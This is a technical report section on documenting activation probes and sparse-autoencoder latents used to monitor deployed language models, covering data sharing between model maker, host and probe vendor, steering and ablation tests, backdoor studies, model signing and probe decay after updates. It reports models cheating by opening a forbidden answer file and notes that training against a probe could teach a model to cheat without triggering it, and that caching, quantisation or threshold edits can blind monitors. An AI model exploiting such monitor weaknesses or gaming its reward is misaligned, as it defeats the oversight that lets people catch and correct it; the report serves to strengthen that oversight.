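No company in this arrangement can complete the record alone. The table lists what each has to hand over.

| Company | Facts it holds | Who needs them |
|---|---|---|
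| Moonshot AI, the model maker | Exact revision and hashes of the weights, chat template, planned updates, any training against a monitor | Baseten and Goodfire |
| Baseten, the host | Number format, serving software and settings, place where the software reads activations, caching rules, live flag rate | Goodfire and the customer |
| Goodfire, the probe maker | Weights or direction, hook point, combining rule, thresholds, both sets of examples, labelling rules, test counts | Baseten to run the monitor, the customer or an auditor to check it |
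| The customer | Behaviour it wants to catch, languages and tasks in its traffic, any fine-tuning, results of reviewed flags | Goodfire and Baseten |

An outside company can find a signal using only a model's weights, but it needs the model maker's training data to learn which examples produced the behaviour. Ai2, an American research institute, publishes its training data and code as well as its models. In a project Ai2 describes, this access let Goodfire trace unwanted behaviour to individual examples from the later stages of training and test targeted fixes.

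Anyone who trains the model further should also disclose whether they used a monitor's score as part of the reward. Goodfire is itself developing training that uses a monitor's score this way. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment in which Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers that they were not to open. Ordinary training taught the models to open it almost every time, so Goodfire used a probe to penalise cheating. Goodfire says this sharply reduced the models' tendency to cheat, but it has tried the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest. Such training could also teach a model to cheat without producing the signal that the probe reads. A monitor that reads the same signal would then miss the cheating, even though its old test results still looked good.

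Baseten, the host, had early access to the weights. Its *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3* thanks Inferact and RadixArk for their help throughout the work, so Baseten may depend on other teams for some details of its software. Baseten's service accepts images and the full million-token context, which error rates from text sessions of moderate length would not cover.

The host may also change the numbers that a probe reads. Qader, writing for Baseten, describes serving an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in NVFP4, a four-bit number format from Nvidia. If Goodfire tested a monitor in one format and Baseten served the model in another, the scores could differ. Duan's results on small models suggest the harm would usually be slight. Baseten could check this after each software update by running test prompts that Goodfire has already scored.

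Caching can change a monitor's result. Qader also reports that Baseten directed requests to reuse more stored results. An agent typically resends its whole history at every step, and a server that has kept its intermediate results for the earlier tokens does not recompute their activations. A probe attached to the server then scores only the new tokens. Suppose a session has 9,000 stored tokens that each scored −1 and 1,000 new ones that each score 2. The average is −0.7 over the whole session but 2 over the new tokens, so a monitor with a threshold of 0 would flag the session only if it averaged the new tokens alone. To match Goodfire's tests, Baseten would have to store the earlier scores or a running total. Signing addresses the separate problem of proving that the served weights are the ones Goodfire tested.

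Goodfire's files have to match the kind of probe it delivers. In an earlier project for Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, Goodfire built probes for personal information on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Some read the model's activations directly, and others read the latents of an SAE that Goodfire had trained on a middle layer. To run a probe that reads SAE latents, a host needs the probe's weights and the SAE's encoder, but not the decoder.

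Goodfire trained the SAE for that project on text in several languages. Only the customer can say which languages its users write in, and only it or its reviewers can say whether a flagged session was harmful. To estimate error rates on live traffic, Goodfire would need the confirmed cases, the number of flags that reviewers rejected, and the results of reviewing a random sample of unflagged sessions.

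Privacy rules can make this exchange difficult. Baseten announced in November 2026 that customers can also use Kimi K3 through Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI applications, where nobody stores prompts or responses. If a monitored service followed the same rule, neither Baseten nor Goodfire could later re-examine a disputed flag. To allow a later check, the customer could keep the session while Baseten kept only its hash, the score, the time and the versions of the model and monitor. In a dispute, the customer could submit the session, Baseten could confirm that the hash matched, and an auditor could run the monitor again. The hash would have to cover everything the model received, including any system instructions the host added, or the second score could differ from the first.

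Buying through Microsoft also places a fifth company between the customer and Goodfire, and updates have to pass through all of them. If Moonshot AI released a revised Kimi K3 and Baseten installed it the same day, Goodfire's error rates would apply to a model the customer no longer used. The contract between the companies should specify how much notice each change requires, who reruns the tests, and whether the monitor keeps blocking sessions or only logs its scores until the tests are done.

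## Testing whether a monitored feature affects behaviour

Error rates measure how well a feature's score predicts harmful cases, but not whether the model uses the information behind the score when it misbehaves. For example, a deception probe might respond to the wording of an instruction to deceive, while the model produces its answer in some other way. Researchers test whether the model uses the information by changing the activations along the feature's direction while the model runs and checking whether the output changes.

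### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a feature's direction to the activations, and ablation removes it. Let x be the activation at the hook point and v the feature's direction, scaled to a length of 1. To steer, a researcher replaces x with

x′ = x + αv

and lets the model compute its remaining layers from x′. The number α is the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. To ablate, the researcher replaces x with

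x′ = x − (v·x)v,

which reduces the score v·x to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

In a toy model with v = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0), the score is 3. Steering with α = 2 gives (6.2, 1.6), which scores 5, and ablation gives (3.2, −2.4), which scores 0. Because the formulas guarantee these score changes in any model, only a change in the text the model then writes shows that the feature affects behaviour.

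To ablate an SAE latent with activation level f and decoder direction d, a researcher subtracts fd from the model's activation vector x. The researcher can also clamp the latent to a fixed value α, using x′ = x + (α − f)d. Both methods keep the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Passing only the SAE's edited reconstruction to the next layer would remove that part, which might by itself change the output.

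In 2024, Anthropic steered latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its production models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) distinguished the claim that a concept is reliably present when a latent is active from the claim that changing the latent changes behaviour in a relevant way. They also warned against reading much into latents for lying or power-seeking, since knowing about lies is different from telling them. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up made the model talk about the bridge. Anthropic let the public try the altered model, *Golden Gate Claude*, for 24 hours. Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) described the original steering experiments as qualitative and set out to evaluate the method.

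### Which parts of a truth probe change the answer

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied ablation to a probe for truth. They gave the chat version of Gemma 2 9B factual statements and instructed it to answer incorrectly when asked whether each was true. The probe, which earlier researchers had designed, reads the residual stream at layer 20 on the prompt's last token. It separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

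The behaviour tested was the model's one-word answer. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Tiwari and colleagues subtracted the logit for "False" from the logit for "True". An ablation flips the answer if it changes the sign of that difference.

To find out which latents the probe reads, they used a Gemma Scope SAE, which approximates x as a sum of latents' directions. Apart from a constant, the probe's score is then

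w·x ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ).

One ranking of the SAE's 16,384 latents used the size of w·dᵢ, which measures alignment with the probe. Another used how much a tiny change in fᵢ would change the difference between the two logits. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both, although chance alone would have put fewer than one there.

The researchers then removed sets of 16 latents and counted the flipped answers, averaging over five samples of 600 statements:

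| Removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction (separate run) | 18.1% | – |
| Latents that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Latents high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Latents best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Latents to which the answer is most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random latents | 0.8% | 0.002 |

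This probe's direction affects the answers, despite the paper's title. Alignment poorly predicted which latents carry the effect because it ignores how active each latent is. Suppose one latent has an alignment (w·d) of 3 and an activation level of 0.1, and another has an alignment of 0.5 and a level of 10. The first adds 0.3 to the score and the second adds 5, but a ranking by alignment puts the first higher. A learned selection that took activation levels into account found 16 latents with almost the same effect as the whole direction. A record that explains a probe by listing latents should therefore state how the developer chose them.

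The contrast is larger in the paper's abstract than in the more careful tests. The abstract gives flip rates of up to 27% for latents high in both rankings and 6% for latents that only the probe ranks highly, but the 27% came from removing 54 latents. When the team ranked the latents using half of the statements and measured flips on the other half, the rates were 12.2% and 8.5%.

The random latents are also a weak control. Most latents are inactive on any given token, so removing 16 at random leaves the activation almost unchanged. The best-aligned latents are a better control for the size of the change. Removing them took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the latents high in both rankings, yet flipped about half as many answers.

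Tiwari and colleagues regard the direction of the flips as further evidence of a causal effect. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from True to False and 4 changed the other way. But the model had originally answered True to 710 of the statements and False to 90, so 12.1% of the True answers flipped and 4.4% of the False answers did, which is a less lopsided result than the raw counts. The model's accuracy also fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so the ablation did not make it more honest.

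This kind of analysis works only if the SAE preserves the information the probe uses. The team also tried it on a probe for reward hacking in Qwen3-8B, using an SAE from Qwen-Scope, but the reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's margin. Removing 50 selected latents changed 32.7% of the probe's classifications on the reconstruction but only 2.1% on the real activations. A developer who ran only the test on the reconstruction would have wrongly concluded that those latents explained the probe.

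Training settings can also change which latents a probe appears to rely on. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes with different penalties on large weights, and all reached at least 98% training accuracy. The overlap between the top 30 latents of the most heavily penalised probe and those of the unpenalised one was 0.07, where 1 means identical lists.

### Controls

**Random directions.** A large enough push in any direction disturbs a model. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the events in generated stories and found that a random direction lowered the measure of social events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and by 7.8 at twice that strength. The probe's direction had a clear effect beyond this. At the lower strength, steering towards social events scored 23.7 points above the random direction, and steering away scored 17.8 points below it.

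One random direction may be unusual, so a good test uses many. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used 20 for each control at 109 combinations of settings. The real direction increased the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144), while random directions of equal length produced almost no gain. Twenty is still a small number for judging a single setting, because a real direction that was no different from the random ones would rank first of 21 by chance 4.8% of the time. Reducing that to 1% takes 99 random directions.

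The same study used two more demanding controls. One repeated the whole procedure with shuffled labels to test whether the method would find an effect in meaningless data. The other matched the directions by how much they disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts, since vectors of equal length can disturb it by very different amounts. The measured effect was also near zero in both controls.

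For latents, the equivalent control is another latent of matched size that is active on the same token. Liu and Deng used such pairs to test whether a latent promotes the tokens its weights suggest, like those listed on its feature page. Removing a latent with a coherent list changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the matched latent. They tested each latent on the text that activated it most, where an effect is easiest to find.

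**Testing at several strengths.** An intervention's effect does not always grow with its strength. When Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the latents that were high in both rankings, the flip rate rose to 31% at 96 latents, then fell to 10% at 126 because the later ones pushed the answer the other way. Testing only the full set would have shown about a third of the peak effect. However, testing many strengths and reporting only the best result can overstate the effect, because one strength may look good by luck. At one strength in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the 95% intervals for both directions excluded zero, but neither result remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

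The record should also give the steering strengths used in a test that finds no effect. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe recovered the truth perfectly, but steering with its direction changed none of the 1,000 answers in each condition. That result is compatible with a true rate of change of up to 0.3%. The steering vectors were at most 8.6% of the length of a typical activation, so the test doesn't rule out an effect from stronger steering. Giving the strength as a share of that length lets readers compare tests on different layers, where the same coefficient α could be large or trivial.

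A single direction may also be too narrow to change the behaviour. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of how much models depend on their written reasoning, found that steering along one probe direction had no more effect than steering along random ones. Steering along eight directions at once changed 14 of 57 examples of one type (25%), compared with at most 5% for any single direction.

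Steering may damage a model's other abilities. Tiwari and colleagues checked that every answer was still "True" or "False", but a model could pass that check even if it could no longer write a sensible paragraph. A developer should therefore also test the steered model on unrelated tasks, including some that require written answers.

### Sixteen backdoored models and a set of well-chosen latents

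A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering the models along a probe direction. They derived the direction from six questions in an Anthropic post, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*.

Steering with the probe direction was no better at switching off the backdoor than steering with random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor does not know the trigger. The team also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

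Such a probe could still detect a backdoor despite this failure. Its direction could reflect a side effect of the trigger, and removing a side effect leaves the backdoor in place. Developers should therefore not assume that a probe that detects a behaviour can also turn it off.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) had more success with latents, mainly by choosing them differently. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". For every latent and tag, they measured how well the latent's activity predicted the tag, and kept the best matches. They then clamped each chosen latent in Gemma 2 9B at 20 strengths while the model followed 20 unrelated instructions.

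A second language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the topic. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any rating is 0. Gibberish that mentions baseball therefore scores 0, as does an answer rated 2, 2 and 0, even though its ordinary mean is 1.33. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the best strength separately for each latent, then measured the score on instructions they had not used to choose the strength.

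At several of the sites, the latents steered about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. Earlier researchers had found that SAEs performed far worse on the same benchmark. Asking for the topic in the prompt still worked better, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a controlled form of damage.

The selection method included a filter for latents with a strong effect on the output, but removing the filter made little difference. Latents chosen only because they predicted a topic mostly produced that topic too. So for topics, prediction seems to be a fairly good sign of a causal role. This may not hold for deception or backdoors, because a model can represent a behaviour without engaging in it.

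### Does a monitor need causal evidence?

A monitor reads activations without changing them, so it only has to predict behaviour. A barometer helps forecast rain even though moving its needle does not change the weather. On this view, error rates on held-out cases are the evidence that matters, and the operator does not need a steering test, which shows whether changing the feature changes behaviour.

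Requiring a causal effect could lead developers to choose worse monitors. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared families of directions for the same concept. In all six of its main combinations, the direction that detected the concept best differed from the one that steered it best. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons steer about as well as trained methods but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), restricting probes to directions with a large effect on the model's later computation made them much better at steering but lowered their median accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4%, which means about 50% more errors.

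The question of whether a feature affects behaviour may not apply to probes that detect misuse. A request for help with a cyberattack is harmful whether or not the model complies, so Google's probes must recognise a property of the prompt. Steering might show whether that property influences the model's refusals, but it would not measure how many such requests the probe misses.

The argument for causal evidence is that there is at least a reason to expect a feature's signal to appear in new situations if the model needs that feature in order to misbehave, but not if the feature has no causal role. Held-out data usually contain the same incidental patterns as the training data, like the mentions of test files in the earlier toy example, so they cannot expose a probe that relies on one. Tiwari and colleagues cite research in which highly accurate probes had picked up the format of the task.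 A developer can test for the patterns they think of, but attackers and new products will introduce others.

A feature can have good error rates and still have no effect on the model's behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) ablated a probe direction for giving in and changing an answer in each of three models. Ablation had no effect in the two models whose probes had quality scores of 0.632 and 0.710, even though the 0.632 probe was statistically significant. In the third model, whose probe scored 0.778, it reduced changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Better probes may be more likely to detect something the model uses, but three models are too few to set a cut-off score.

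Causal evidence also has limits. Removing the truth direction left about 82% of answers unchanged, so the model often reached the same answer without it. Coincidental patterns in a narrow dataset can also make an ablation misleading. If every deceptive prompt contains the word "secretly", the model may use that word to decide what to do. A probe for the word would then pass the causal test but fail on prompts that express the same idea differently.

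An experiment could settle much of this. A developer would train, say, 40 probes for one behaviour, all with similar held-out error rates, and measure how much ablating each one changes the behaviour. The developer would then freeze the probes and test them on new languages, new prompt formats and an updated model. Suppose the 20 probes with the largest causal effects kept a recall of 80% and the others fell to 50%. Causal tests would then be worth running, because they would have predicted a failure that the held-out error rates did not. If both groups fell to 65%, the developer could skip the causal tests and collect more varied examples instead. Testing the restricted probes from *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* in the same way would show whether these less accurate probes are more stable.

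Until someone runs such an experiment, every monitor should first be tested under distribution shift, because this measures the feared failure directly. Causal tests add the most for monitors of the model's own misbehaviour, such as Goodfire's monitor for reward hacking, where real cases may be too rare or too varied to collect a convincing test set. Causal tests are also essential if the developer also plans to steer with the feature.

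### A worked entry

The entry below uses Tiwari and colleagues' results for the 16 latents that ranked high for both the probe and the answer.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feature | Truth probe, Gemma 2 9B chat version, layer 20 residual stream, last prompt token |
| Intervention | Subtract the contributions of 16 latents of the matching Gemma Scope SAE |
| Strength | Full removal, on average 5.7% of the activation's length; partial removal not tested |
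| Behaviour measured | One-word True or False answer under an instruction to deceive |
| Effect | 12.1% of answers flipped |
| Interval | About 9.5% to 14.7% |
| Controls | 16 random latents: 0.8%. 16 best-aligned latents, removing 13.9% of the length: 6.1%. Random directions of equal size: not tested |
| Side effects | All answers still True or False; accuracy down from 40.3% to 33.0% in a sample of 800. Unrelated abilities and longer answers: not tested |
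| Other settings | Other instructions and other chat models: not tested |

The interval is calculated from one sample of 600 statements, treated as independent. The published standard deviation of one percentage point across five samples understates the uncertainty, because five samples of 600 from a pool of 1,600 statements must overlap. The effect also depends heavily on the subject and the wording, so a single average would be a poor forecast for a new topic. In a balanced test, the same procedure flipped 24% of answers to affirmative statements about translations. It flipped no answers to affirmative statements about classes of animals, but 14% when the statements about animals were negated.

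Many monitors will have no causal results, which can be recorded in one line: "Causal effect: not tested; the monitor detects a property of the user's request." "No effect found" is a different claim and needs the full entry, with the number of trials, the strengths tested and the largest effect the test could have missed.

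## Model signing and AI bills of materials: tying the record to the model in use

Every error rate or causal result in a record applies to one probe or latent, read from one set of model weights. If an operator installs a revised model or edits a threshold but leaves the old record in place, a reader cannot tell that the record is out of date. Software developers already bind documents to exact files with cryptographic hashes, digital signatures and bills of materials (inventories of what a product contains). These tools detect any change to a file, even a harmless one, so a developer also needs evidence about which changes damage a monitor.

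### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. The same bytes always give the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A record that contains a probe file's hash therefore identifies the file even after someone renames or copies it.

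But a person who can replace the file can often replace the hash beside it too. Digital signatures make this detectable. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the hash, but only the holder of the private key can make a valid one.

OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source software security, publishes a format for signing AI models. The signing program hashes every file in the model bundle, such as the weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets, and lists the hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest once and stores the signature in a separate file. The format also has a section for custom fields, but OpenSSF says support for it is still to come, so developers cannot yet rely on it to record a hook point.

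To verify a model, a program has to do three things:

1. Recompute the hash of every file and compare it with the manifest.
2. Check the signature on the manifest with the signer's public key.
3. Check that the key belongs to the expected person or organisation.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes two ways to do the last check. With an ordinary pair of keys, the verifier must already know and trust the public key. With the signing service Sigstore, a certificate ties the key to an identity, and a public log records the signature. The command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the user to name the expected signer, because a stranger's signature on a tampered model would also be mathematically valid.

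IBM signs some of its Granite models and tells users to make sure, before verifying a signature, that they have not added, removed or changed any files. An outside company such as Goodfire should therefore not put its probe in the model maker's folder, because the extra file could cause the maker's signature to fail verification. It can instead sign a separate folder that contains the probe and the model's hashes.

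Companies have started by signing whole models. NVIDIA uses the OpenSSF format to sign every model it hosts in its NGC Catalog. IBM still calls its signing experimental. The text of its instructions names version 1.0.1 of the signing library, but the command installs version 1.1.1.

### Which fields SPDX and CycloneDX already have

A bill of materials can record what each file is for and how the files relate, which a manifest of hashes does not. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX 3.0.1 (2024) covers AI models and datasets as well as software, and ISO has a draft international standard based on SPDX that includes its AI and dataset parts. Ecma International has published CycloneDX 1.7 as a standard. Some commercial tools already produce both formats. JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* describes exports as CycloneDX 1.7 or SPDX 3.0.

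The table shows where a developer could put the facts about a probe or SAE.

| Fact | SPDX 3.0.1 | CycloneDX 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of feature | typeOfModel | Model architecture, in the model card |
| Width, sparsity penalty, seed | hyperparameter | Hyperparameter property |
| Rescaling of activations | modelDataPreprocessing | Custom property |
| Error rates | metric | Quantitative analysis, in the model card |
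| Threshold used for those rates | metricDecisionThreshold | Custom property |
| Known failures | limitation | Considerations, in the model card |
| Monitored model | Link to another package | Link to another component |
| Hook point, combining rule, latent index | Extension | Custom property |
| Threshold on the live server, unit of an alarm | Extension | Custom property |

A developer could record a hook point in the SPDX hyperparameter field, which accepts any name and value. But SPDX's *hyperparameter* entry defines the field as a setting chosen before training, and a developer usually chooses a latent's index afterwards. Allowing any name also allows errors such as the Qwen team's two ways of counting layers, and a format checker would accept both. A shared extension should standardize the names and the way layers are counted.

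SPDX's *metricDecisionThreshold* field records only the threshold used to calculate a reported metric, such as recall. An operator can run the monitor at another threshold without making that entry false, so the record needs a separate field for the threshold in use. All the SPDX fields in the table are optional. The AI profile requires a licence for every AI package, but a developer can leave out the error rates and still conform.

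CycloneDX permits a model card only on a component of the type "machine-learning-model", so a probe with a model card has to be listed as a model of its own. According to *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.ModelCard*, the card derives from Google's TensorFlow Model Card Toolkit, which helps explain why it lacks the same fields as the model cards discussed earlier. CycloneDX also lets developers list a model's ancestors, as its *AI models and model cards* does for a speech model built on an older one. Listing the monitored model as a probe's ancestor would mislead readers, because the probe reads that model's activations and is not a modified copy of it. An extension could instead define a link such as "reads activations from".

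### A manifest for an invented probe

Suppose a developer has trained a probe for cyber misuse with a threshold of 0.70. The table shows its bill of materials. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters, and for simplicity one folder holds everything.

| File | Hash | Made from |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 7d1e | The model maker's release |
| Tokenizer | b204 | The model maker's release |
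| Activation data, with labels | 51c9 | 7d1e, b204 |
| Training code | e83a | Written by the developer |
| Probe file | 0f6b | 51c9, e83a |
| Threshold file | c47d | 0f6b, 51c9 |
| Evaluation report | 92a5 | 7d1e, b204, 0f6b, c47d |

The developer saves this table as a file in the same folder, so the signature also covers the links. How signatures and bills of materials should fit together is still an open question. A contributor named ralphbean has asked the OpenSSF project whether the signature should include the hashes of such accompanying documents.

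Now someone changes the threshold to 0.80, so that a prompt with a score of 0.73 no longer raises a flag. The new threshold file has the hash 18e2. The manifest has not changed, so its signature is still valid, but the new hash does not match the one in the manifest, and the program can identify the threshold file as the cause. If the person also writes 18e2 into the manifest, the hashes match but the signature is no longer valid.

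The developer may have had a good reason for the change. They hold the private key, so they can enter 18e2 in the threshold row and sign the folder again, and both checks will pass. But the evaluation report's row still lists c47d, which no longer matches any file. A program that looks up every hash in the last column would correctly reject that row, because the developer measured the error rates at a threshold of 0.70. OpenSSF's format does not include this check, so the developer has to add it.

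None of these checks would detect a threshold set outside the signed file either. If the server takes its threshold from a settings page, the signed file can list 0.70 while the monitor runs at 0.80. The server should read the threshold from the signed file and store the file's hash with every flag.

Publishing the hash of a file that contains a secret threshold can also reveal the threshold. An outsider who knows the file's format can write a version for each of the 101 thresholds from 0.00 to 1.00, hash each one and see which matches the published hash. A company that wants to keep its thresholds private, as Google did with Gemini, should add a long random number to the file before hashing it.

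### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows only that a particular key holder signed these exact bytes, not that the labels were right, that the test resembled real traffic or that anyone ran the test at all. If the developer in the example replaced c47d with 18e2 in the evaluation report's row without measuring anything, every automatic check would pass. If Google had signed the Gemini results, the signature would have been valid even though the listed test-set sizes do not fit the error rates.

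Each link in the record is also a claim, such as that the training code made the probe from the activation data. An auditor can test this claim by rerunning the code on the same data and comparing the new probe with the original. The two files may have different hashes even if the claim is true, because small rounding differences change the last digits of the weights. Comparing the probes' scores on the same prompts is therefore a fairer test than comparing hashes.

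Customers who use a model over the internet cannot hash the weights in the server's memory. A signature helps a host such as Baseten confirm that it downloaded the right files, but customers still have to trust the host about which model it runs. If the host converts the weights to four bits, the converted file has a new hash that the model maker never signed. The host then has to sign that file itself and record which original it came from.

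### Frozen probes on updated models

A changed hash shows that the model file is different, but doesn't measure how much the change degrades a probe's performance. Several experiments from 2026 trained probes on one model, froze them and tested them on an altered version of that model. Three of them used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that pairs harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, with similarly worded harmful ones, such as how to kill a person.

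| Study | Change to the model | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Tsatsos | Distillation, four model families | −0.011 to +0.010 |
| Tsatsos | Instruction tuning, same families | −0.006 to +0.027 |
| Duan | Twelve updates, two models | Median −0.005 |
| Bakker and Louizos | Fine-tuning for refusals, Qwen2.5-3B | −0.080 to −0.098 |
| Bakker and Louizos | Fine-tuning for refusals, Qwen2.5-7B | −0.048 to −0.081 |
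| Bakker and Louizos | Quantisation to 4 or 8 bits, Qwen2.5-3B | −0.036 and −0.023 |
| Bakker and Louizos | Quantisation to 4 or 8 bits, Qwen2.5-7B | −0.002 and −0.003 |

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studied the largest updates. In distillation, a developer trains a model on text written by a stronger one, in this case 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1. Distillation rotated the direction that separates unsafe prompts from safe ones by 30° to 35°, but the probes still ranked prompts about as well as before.

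Geometry explains why such a large rotation can have so little effect on a probe's performance. Suppose the safe and unsafe activations form two round clouds with the same standard deviation, and their centres are d′ standard deviations apart along the best direction. For a probe turned by an angle θ from that direction, the separation is d′ cos θ and the AUC is Φ(d′ cos θ/√2), where Φ is the normal distribution function. If a correctly aligned probe has an AUC of 0.93, one that is 30° off has an AUC of 0.90. Tsatsos's probes did better than this formula predicts, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions that do not affect the probes' output.

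In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) report results that look much worse than Tsatsos's, although they fine-tuned on only 256 or 512 examples. The size of an update is evidently a poor guide to its effect on a probe. The studies also differed in method, with Tsatsos selecting a good layer for each probe and Bakker and Louizos averaging over six layers, some of them probably worse choices.

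The token position a probe reads may also matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for a text's authorship before and after post-training, the later training stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Probes reading tokens within the text transferred with little loss, but those reading the position where the model forms its answer transferred only partially. Duan's probes read the last token of a chat prompt, just before the answer, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of plain text. This difference in position may explain some of the damage Duan found with other prompt sets.

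A probe's old threshold may stop working even if its AUC stays stable. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, on the base models. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%, although the AUC on this benchmark changed by at most 0.042.

This can happen because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, harmful scores follow one with mean 2.49 and the same standard deviation, and the threshold is 1.645. The false positive rate is 5%, recall is 80% and the AUC is 0.96. If an update raises every score by 0.5, the AUC stays at 0.96, but the false positive rate rises to 12.6%. Recall also rises, to 91%, so a developer who tested only on attacks would think the monitor had improved.

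Small drops in AUC can also come with larger losses of recall at strict thresholds. Across all of Duan's updates, the median harmfulness probe lost 0.024 of AUC but ten percentage points of recall at a false positive rate of 1%. After fine-tuning, 13.75% of the probes across all four tasks fell below 0.70, the minimum AUC that Duan had set in advance for a usable monitor.

**Serving software and hardware.** Many developers fine-tune by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the server can keep separate or merge into the main file. Duan compared the two arrangements in 720 matched tests. The median difference in AUC was zero, and only three pairs had a large drop under one arrangement but not the other. Merging changes the hash of the weights file, but the drops in AUC came from the fine-tuning before it. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) reports AUCs for a different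 internal safety signal: 0.790 on an ordinary processor, 0.777 on a graphics processor and 0.796 on a graphics processor in a 16-bit format. These results agree with Khatri's finding that serving settings seldom change a probe's result.

A probe's weights can have the right dimensions for a model from another family and still work poorly on it. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, but when Bakker and Louizos moved probes between them, the average AUC was 0.64 on tasks about whether the models' own answers were safe. Anchored probes, which describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of examples, raised the average to 0.84. Anchored probes that combined several layers also lost no more than 0.012 AUC after Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned.

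A record for an anchored probe needs to include the anchor texts, in order, and their original activations, because recomputing the activations on the updated model sometimes made the probe worse. Anchored probes still need to be tested on each new model. One that predicted whether a model would solve a maths problem fell to a score of about 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.79.

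### Latents after fine-tuning and quantisation

An SAE latent may be more sensitive than a probe to changes in the model's weights because it has a cut-off. For example, if rounding the weights lowers a score from 0.52 to 0.48, a linear probe's output falls by 0.04, while the output of a JumpReLU latent with a cut-off of 0.5 falls from 0.52 to zero.

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran the same tokens through full-precision and quantised versions of Gemma 2 2B and compared each latent's activity. At seven bits per weight, 18.7% of the active latents degraded, and at six bits only 51.3% survived. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, improved in both cases under one method of measuring it. An operator who approved the quantised model on perplexity alone would have missed the damage. The study used simple rounding, so these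 percentages may differ for the more careful quantisation methods that many hosts use.

Fine-tuning can also change which latents are active while barely changing the SAE's reconstruction error. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied one fixed SAE throughout a model's reinforcement learning. Reconstruction error, as a share of the variance, rose only from 0.521 to 0.539, but the overlap between the original and final sets of active latents fell to 0.716. If the comparison was token by token, about 27 of the 32 latents active on each token stayed the same. The active latents changed most near the model's output.

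Reconstruction error is therefore a weak test for a monitor that depends on one latent. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), deleting the smallest half of the weights in Gemma 3 1B cut the average number of active latents from 11.4 to 4.5, but the official SAE still reconstructed the activations fairly well, with an error of 0.077. If the monitored latent had stopped activating in that model, the monitor would raise no alarms, and the operator might conclude that there was no misuse.

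### When to void a record and what to recheck

The experiments support different responses to different changes.

| Change | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model, or a retrained SAE | Void the record | The weights or the latent's index no longer refer to the same thing |
| Training the model against the monitor | Void the record | The model can learn to avoid the signal |
| Fine-tuning, distillation or a new revision | Suspend the error rates and repeat all tests | Damage is common and hard to predict |
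| Quantisation, for a latent | Repeat all tests | Many latents can change while perplexity looks fine |
| Quantisation, for a probe | Quick recheck | Large drops are rare but do occur |
| New serving software or hardware, or a merged adapter | Quick recheck | Measured differences are very small |
| New threshold | Recalculate error rates from stored scores | The scores have not changed |
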